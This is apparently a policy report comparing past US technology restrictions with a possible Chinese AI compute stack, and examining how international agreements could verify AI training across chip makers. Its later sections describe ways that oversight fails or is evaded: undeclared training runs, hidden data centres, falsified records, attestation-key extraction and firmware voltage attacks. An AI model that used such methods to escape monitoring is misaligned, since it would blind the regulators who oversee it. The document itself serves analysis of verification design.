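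In June 2026 China submitted LineShine, a new machine from the Shenzhen centre that BIS had listed five years earlier. It took first place in the TOP500 with 2,198 petaflops, and *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that it stayed there in November. Its processors use the widespread Arm instruction set, for which plenty of software already exists. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that LineShine supports more than 220 applications, 22 of them on the whole machine. It also came first in the memory-heavy test on which TaihuLight had done badly.

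LineShine is weaker at AI. It came fourth on a test with the lower-precision numbers that AI uses, at less than half the speed of the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Cloud companies don't submit their largest AI clusters to the list. If they did, LineShine would not be in the top five, according to Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in The Express Tribune. None of the other nine fastest machines on the June list uses Chinese processors, so this replacement has not spread beyond China.

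### Huawei after Google

When BIS added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, Google stopped providing its services for new Huawei phones. Those phones came without the Play Store, Google Maps and YouTube, and without background software that many other apps need for notifications and location. Huawei could keep using Android itself because Google publishes its core code, and the export rules exempt published code, including PyTorch.

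Losing Google's services hardly affected Huawei's phones in mainland China, where the main ones had been unavailable for years and people already used Chinese app stores, including Huawei's. The loss mattered a great deal in Europe and other markets. Huawei's phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021. But Huawei also lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020 and sold its Honor brand that year, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the missing Google services.

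Huawei began work on its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2015, according to 人民日报's *鸿蒙操作系统终端设备数突破1亿台* (2026). The company presented the system in 2019 and put it on phones in 2021. Those versions reused Android's published code and ran Android apps, so customers could switch and keep the apps they had installed. This gave Huawei time to persuade developers to write apps for HarmonyOS itself.

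Huawei dropped Android in October 2024. The new version of its operating system, HarmonyOS 5, contains no Android code and cannot directly run Android apps, according to 凤凰网's *鸿蒙终端设备数突破1亿台，余承东称生态越过规模临界点、迈入新阶段* (2026). The change came almost five and a half years after Google's withdrawal and nine years after the project began. Huawei has spent more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on HarmonyOS.

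On 24 November 2026 Huawei said that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running HarmonyOS 5 or later, with over 460,000 apps and services available. A week earlier, TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026) had reported an independent estimate of about the same size. Yu Chengdong, head of Huawei's consumer business, put the total at 103 million on 2 December. Google counted more than three billion active Android devices in 2021, about 30 times as many.

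HarmonyOS has replaced Android for Huawei's Chinese customers, but nearly all its users are probably in China. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) gives no breakdown by country, but until at least 2025 Huawei sold its phones abroad with a different system that still used Android's code. Yu counted only about 17,000 overseas apps and services. Most people outside China have no reason to switch yet, because many would be unable to get the apps for their bank or transport service, or the messaging app their friends use.

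Google already had little influence over phones in China. But Huawei's developers no longer depend on Google's code, so Google's decisions about what Android does, which apps it supports and how it handles security don't affect Huawei's phones. The US government also can't threaten to cut Huawei off from that code again.

### Chip design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange the billions of transistors on an advanced chip, check that the circuit works and prepare the files a factory uses to make it. Three suppliers dominate the field. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned with roots in the United States. In 2025 Chinese state media put their combined share of the Chinese market at more than 70 percent.

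Huawei lost normal access to these suppliers after its listing in 2019. In August 2022 BIS went further and required licences to export software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a new type for the most advanced manufacturing processes. Chinese factories couldn't make such chips, and Chinese companies could still buy tools for older designs, so the rule had little effect on their daily work.

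The restrictions of May 2025 were much broader. During a trade dispute, the Commerce Department told all three suppliers that they needed licences for sales to China, and Synopsys stopped taking new orders there. About 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's had come from China the year before. Washington lifted the restrictions about five weeks later, at the beginning of July, as part of a deal that also covered Chinese exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. The suppliers restored access before most customers could have moved a project to other tools.

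Chinese alternatives existed, but in 2025 no Chinese supplier offered a full set of tools that could replace the big three for the most advanced digital chips. Empyrean, the best-known supplier, is strong in tools for analogue circuits and display panels, and other companies cover particular steps such as simulation or testing. In 2023 Huawei said it and its partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, a technology the leading factories had introduced almost a decade earlier.

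Chip designers have good reasons to avoid unproven tools. A mistake that the software misses can ruin a production run and waste months of work and tens of millions of dollars. The tools also rely on detailed models of how a factory's transistors behave, which factories develop with the leading software suppliers. A Chinese software company cannot easily learn to design for a manufacturing process that no Chinese factory has. CUDA's rivals face a similar difficulty with large training runs.

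Chinese engineers began work on an EDA system called Panda in 1986, when Western export controls kept out most foreign tools, and finished it in the early 1990s. Foreign suppliers then entered the Chinese market with better products, and Panda never won many users. This supports the argument that foreign sales can weaken a domestic rival, although Panda came long before China had a large chip industry or its current subsidies.

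The dependence on American tools gave Washington something to trade in 2025, and BIS can still investigate misuse by the suppliers' customers, as it did in the Cadence case. But after the threat of May 2025, every Chinese chip designer knew that access could end within a day. Any serious replacement that results would take years to appear.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | What Washington withheld | Substitute at the start | Time and quality of replacement | Where it spread | What the United States lost |
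|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Strong encryption without key recovery | Public methods and foreign products | Almost immediate, comparable quality | Many countries | The power to keep encryption weak abroad |
| Satellites | Sales without a State Department licence, and Chinese launches | European manufacturers | Three years to an "ITAR-free" offer, which still contained American parts | Europe, for launches in China | Approval of some foreign satellites, and a presence at Chinese launch sites |
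| Supercomputers | Intel processors for four organisations | Sunway chips since 2011 | About three years for Tianhe-2, fast but hard to program | China | Public information about China's fastest machines |
| Google's services | Services for new Huawei phones | Android's public code and Chinese app stores | Two years to a compatible system on phones, over five to an independent one | Mostly China | Google's influence over Huawei's software |
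| Chip design software | Tools for the newest transistors, and nearly all tools for five weeks in 2025 | Chinese tools for some tasks | Incomplete in 2025 | Mostly China | Little so far |

Only the supercomputers and HarmonyOS became parallel systems that lasted. An early start helped both, but it does not fully explain why they lasted, because foreign encryption companies and European satellite makers also had good products from the beginning. Their customers never had to give up American products entirely, since they could combine them with foreign ones or go through the trouble of getting a licence. The Chinese supercomputing centres and Huawei could not get what they wanted at all, and Washington kept the restrictions in place for years.

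Both also had funding for a product that was worse at first. The Chinese state funded Sunway, and Huawei could cover the cost of HarmonyOS from its other businesses. Sunway's users in government laboratories and HarmonyOS's users in a phone market without Google were likely to stay. Both products could also reuse existing software. TaihuLight ran programs written in common languages, even if slowly, and HarmonyOS ran Android apps until it had enough of its own.

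Most of these conditions hold for CUDA in China. Huawei launched CANN before its own listing, public purchasing rules guarantee buyers, and torch_npu lets labs keep their PyTorch code much as HarmonyOS let customers keep their Android apps. The restrictions on Nvidia's best chips have lasted since 2022, though with interruptions. But Chinese labs can still use CUDA on the chips they own, and Beijing has let them buy some H200s. Their access is somewhere between that of Huawei after 2019 and that of the chip designers who went back to American tools in July 2025.

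Hardware makes CUDA harder to replace than the technologies in the earlier cases. Once Huawei had written HarmonyOS, it could copy it onto another phone for free, but every lab that moves to CANN needs thousands of scarce chips. Supercomputers also need chips, but TaihuLight used 40,960 processors, fewer than the number of cards in Meituan's training cluster alone.

The earlier cases give less reason to expect a replacement for CUDA outside China. A cloud company in Malaysia or an AI lab in France resembles the satellite buyers of 2000, who found the American rules annoying but could usually tolerate them. Neither Chinese supercomputer processors nor HarmonyOS has won a large market abroad. If Washington cut off whole regions instead of requiring them to report, more of those customers would be in Huawei's position.

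Encryption is the most instructive case for oversight. Key recovery would have given the authorities access to what users were doing. It raised suspicion even about products without it, and the government stopped insisting on it. The government still required export reports, but American companies filed them, and foreign users didn't have to install anything. A program such as Fleet Intelligence, which runs on the customer's own machines, falls somewhere between key recovery and export reporting.

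Five cases are too few to establish which conditions mattered most, especially since several conditions occurred together. Three of the cases concern China, where the same drive for self-sufficiency supported every replacement, and two of those involve Huawei. The cases are also famous partly because somebody built an alternative or claimed to have built one. Jet engines have attracted less attention in this debate, and China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Western engines after years of work on a Chinese engine. Including more cases like the C919 would make dependence look more durable.

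A strong domestic programme can also be the reason for a restriction. BIS listed Sugon and the Wuxi institute because they were leading China's supercomputer programme, so some of the strongest replacements follow restrictions because the US targeted the strongest rivals. Without records of the systems already running on Chinese chips in 2011, before the ban, TaihuLight would look like a clear case of a ban that backfired.

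## Would a parallel stack be beyond oversight?

Most of the world's AI computing capacity outside CUDA belongs to American companies. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, but both companies still have to obey US law. Moving off Nvidia's stack therefore ends oversight through Nvidia's software but may leave other kinds, such as US regulation, in place.

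A Chinese lab that trains on Huawei's Ascend chips in China escapes more oversight. It needs no American licence, sends Nvidia no telemetry and faces no location checks. But Chinese law still applies to it, outsiders can test any model it publishes, and an agreement between states could cover its data centres.

### What China requires of AI developers

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the Chinese public generally has to make two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the service. Developers' disclosures in this process include their risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and cybersecurity, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*. Compliance Week reports that regulators also collect information about training data and safety controls during inspections. Beijing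 can thus learn things from a developer that Washington could not learn from Nvidia's telemetry.

The most detailed requirements concern content. One technical guideline calls for developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated material (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). The regulator can enforce its rules, but a check for banned content or missing labels would not reveal whether a model could help someone design a pathogen.

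Extreme risks have featured more in Chinese guidance since 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI in that year's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The framework recommends emergency "circuit breakers" under human authority, but it isn't binding. A third version, published in September 2026, covers AI agents and open-source models. The AI clause that China added to its Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

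Stricter rules may follow in China. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to test large models. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that officials are also planning safety standards from development to deployment and legislation that covers computing power, but have given no date for either. Compliance Week argues that regulators could extend the existing security assessment to dangerous capabilities just by writing new standards.

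The 2023 rules exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public. A lab could therefore train a powerful model and use it internally for months without making either filing, whatever chips it used. Chinese labs may also do little beyond what regulators ask. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority.

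### Beijing's powers over Huawei's stack

The Chinese government has broad legal powers to demand Huawei's help. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and security agencies technical assistance. Since September 2021, makers of network products have also had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If that rule covers a flaw in Huawei's AI software, the state would learn of it before most customers.

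Huawei writes the driver and firmware for its Ascend chips, so it is as well placed as Nvidia to add a reporting feature or a licence check. Beijing can also obtain information without changing the software. State-owned telecom companies run large clusters of Chinese chips, and a cloud operator can monitor its tenants.

No public evidence shows that Beijing has used its powers over Huawei's stack for AI safety. Outsiders don't know whether Ascend firmware can report training runs, whether Huawei could disable a chip it has sold, or which agency would give the order. Huawei's published CANN code doesn't settle these questions, because the firmware is separate.

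A reporting feature in Ascend would also raise the same suspicions abroad as one in an Nvidia chip. A Malaysian cloud company that distrusts the US government with access to its machines has no obvious reason to trust the Chinese government with it. Even if the Chinese government watched every Ascend cluster closely, other countries would learn only what it chose to share.

### Safety measures that work on any chip

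In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced that it had deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text used for training and from the simulated environments where the model practised tasks, but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the safety measures. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the previous model's score as 33 percent. The measures therefore removed

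(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

of the improvement that the new model would otherwise have made.

Moonshot could do this because it chose the training data. The same filter would work on chips from Nvidia, Huawei or Google, and no chip maker had to cooperate. But the measure was voluntary, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power could then train the model further on hacking data. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools about a week before Moonshot's announcement, which may have given other labs a reason to take similar steps.

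Foreign governments can also test Chinese models without access to the chips that trained them. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

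Testing published weights is more useful for judging danger than reading a chip's power use, but it can happen only after release, when nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Testers also learn nothing about models that a lab keeps to itself. Their access depends partly on Beijing's policy towards open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Chinese leaders want both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them. If they stopped labs from publishing weights, foreign testers would lose access even to models trained on Nvidia chips.

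### How could inspectors check several makers' chips?

Foreign governments would need China's consent to learn about unpublished models. The two governments have no treaty on AI training. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that at their September 2026 summit they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's support in 2023 for UN discussions about an international AI institution, which falls far short of agreeing to admit foreign inspectors to a data centre.

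Suppose, however, that both countries agreed to report training runs above a certain size. Inspectors could combine several kinds of evidence:

| Method | What it can show | What it needs from the chip maker | Does it work without CUDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | How many chips exist, and what their owners claim to run | Production and sales records | Yes |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Serial numbers and a way to recognise genuine chips | Yes |
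| Power measurements | How much computing a site could have done | Nothing essential, though test chips help | Yes, after tests on each type of chip |
| Network measurements | What enters and leaves a site | Nothing, if inspectors measure at the boundary | Yes |
| Replaying part of a computation | Whether a declared job really produced the recorded result | Matching chips and software | Yes, with a separate setup for each stack |

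Inspectors would start with declarations and compare them with records from several suppliers, because one record is not enough. Because Huawei was short of memory in 2025, an inspector who counted only processor dies might have suspected it of hiding about half a million chips that didn't exist.

Inspectors can then visit data centres, count chips and look for undeclared cables. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The model for such inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which visits nuclear sites with the host state's consent and cannot switch them off remotely.

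**Power.** An electricity meter puts a ceiling on how much computing a site has done. An H100 can carry out at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and uses up to 700 watts, which is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take at least

10²⁵ / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10¹² joules,

or about 2 gigawatt-hours. A site of H100s that had used less than that could not have crossed the threshold with 16-bit numbers. The same reasoning works for Ascend once inspectors have measured the efficiency of a few sample chips. It says less about a large site, since 10 megawatts would supply 2 gigawatt-hours in just over eight days. Recognising training from the pattern of power use is harder to transfer between makers, because Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier only on Nvidia GPUs.

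**Network traffic.** Training normally requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore let an international body limit the speed of connections between chips, so that they could run models but not train large ones. New training methods make this limit less reliable. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. Developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way, though frontier models are far larger.

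Inspectors could also record what crosses the boundary of a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would work as follows:

1. It calculates hashes of the data passing through and sends only those to the inspector.
2. The operator keeps the original data and uses an optical splitter to confirm that nothing except hashes reaches the inspector.
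3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random.
4. The operator supplies the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks that it produces the same hashes and fits the declared work.

Random checks can catch small amounts of cheating. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have a 96 percent chance of detecting an operator who falsified one record in a thousand.

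Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, which would matter greatly between the United States and China. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. But the device is designed to detect results leaving the site rather than the training itself, and it works only if inspectors can rule out hidden cables and radio links.

**Replay.** To let an inspector check a training run, a developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals and give the inspector hashes of them. The inspector would later choose some intervals, rerun them from the saved copies and compare the results. A 90-day run with hourly copies has 2,160 intervals. Rerunning 20 would take less than 1 percent of the original computing power and, by the formula above, would have an 88 percent chance of exposing a developer who had falsified a tenth of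 the run. If only 1 percent were false, a 95 percent chance of exposing it would require rerunning about 300 intervals, or 14 percent of the original computing power.

Replay is the method most affected by the choice of stack. An honestly reported run on Ascend might not match a replay on Nvidia because of rounding differences. The replay facility would need the same chips and software versions as the developer, or a rule for how much the results may differ. DeepSeek's effort to make its kernels match bit for bit could make replay easier. Ansari classifies this kind of proof as still requiring research. Replay also would not expose a second training run that the developer never declared.

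*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes checks that rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. An engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it whether the run uses CUDA or CANN.

### Finding undeclared chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include measurements outside the chip and three include replay. It concludes that monitoring known data centres is feasible, but that efforts to find hidden ones would fail first as dangerous models came to need fewer chips.

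By its own account, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew an average of only 150 kilowatts. A less efficient stack would be somewhat easier to spot. If an Ascend 910C drew as much power as an H100 and did 60 percent of the work, a 10-megawatt site would have the computing power of only 6,000 H100s.

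A Chinese stack is a bigger problem for tracking new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's approach relies on only a few companies making advanced processors, memory and manufacturing equipment. Inspectors could follow Nvidia's chips from TSMC's factories to a data centre without China's help, but tracking Ascend chips would require access to SMIC and to Chinese memory makers.

If China joined an agreement, a parallel stack might add only a manageable number of factories to oversee. If it stayed out, it could supply itself and sell chips to other countries that refused to join. Treaty members could withhold chips from all these countries if everyone depended on Nvidia, so a parallel stack would weaken enforcement even though inspectors could still check Ascend data centres.

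### The risks of relying on one vendor

Keeping everyone on CUDA would make oversight depend on Nvidia's security. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, software that cloud companies use to give customers' programs access to GPUs. A malicious customer could use the flaw to take control of the whole server. Someone with that control could also alter the cloud company's telemetry.

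Attestation can fail too. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from an Intel server processor. They showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on that processor. Petrie and Aarne warn of a different attack, in which someone changes a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks a firmware signature. A chip without protection against this can accept firmware that its maker never signed.

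Using several vendors reduces the damage from a single flaw, though not as much as it might seem. Suppose each vendor has a 10 percent chance in a given year of a flaw that lets owners fake their reports. With one vendor, there is a 10 percent chance that all reports become unreliable. With four vendors whose flaws are independent, the chance that all of them fail is only 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least one fails is

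1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Variety among vendors protects a regulator better against accidents than against deliberate cheating, because a lab that wanted to hide its work could buy chips from the vendor with the flaw.

Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to the customers it would oversee, and its priorities may not match a safety regulator's. For example, its requirement for neoclouds leaves out American cloud companies, even though leading labs train their models on American machines. If Nvidia made a mistake in its integrity check, or a government secretly ordered it to approve altered firmware, an outside auditor might never find out.

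Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one country the power to disable chips remotely. Their objection would hold even if Nvidia were honest and its software flawless, because the US government could still change the rules.

### Three designs compared

| Design | Coverage | Trust | Incentive to leave CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through one vendor | At most Nvidia's chips, about 63% of world capacity | Depends on Nvidia and the US government | High, because leaving ends the oversight |
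| Common standards across vendors | New chips from every maker that takes part | Shared rules and open designs, but each maker still builds its own chips | Low, unless some makers stay out |
| Measurements outside the chip | Any chip at a site that admits inspectors, including older ones | Each side can inspect or supply the equipment | Very low, because other chips face the same checks |

The one-vendor design is the only one that already operates at any scale, and it works well for finding smuggled Nvidia chips. It is poorly suited to overseeing frontier labs, because Google and Anthropic do most of their work on other chips. It also gives customers a reason to leave CUDA. Suppose the CUDA stack is worth 100 to a lab, Ascend is worth 97, and a reporting requirement lowers a stack's value by 5. If only Nvidia requires reports, CUDA's value falls to 95 and the lab switches to Ascend. If both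 stacks carry the same requirement, CUDA is worth 95 and Ascend 92, so the lab stays.

Common standards would create that equal treatment, and some of the parts already exist. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly developed Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware and holds the chip's identity. Ansari notes that flexHEG researchers suggest using Caliptra or a similar open design for the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne want their system to work with chips from different makers, and guess that developers might accept an extra 1 to 2 percent in cost under normal conditions, or 5 percent if regulations demanded it.

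Even with a shared standard, a verifier must still trust each maker. The verifier can read attestation reports from Nvidia and Huawei in the same format, but each company still supplies the keys behind its own reports and could build chips that break the rules. Adding the hardware would also take years. Modified network cards could be quicker, but they might miss some traffic from Ascend 910 chips, which have built-in network connections.

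Measurements outside the chip are the best fit for an agreement between the United States and China. They cover chips that the two countries already own, and neither has to trust the other's firmware. But they require access to each site, and hidden sites are hard to find. A lab could not avoid the measurements by changing chips, but it might move its work to a country that refused inspections.

These measurements are also less precise than a chip's own records. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as an open question whether the measurements can cover every case on chips without built-in security. The draft treaty requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify what they are doing. That rule would work equally well on Nvidia and Ascend chips, but a government would have to value the agreement highly to accept it.
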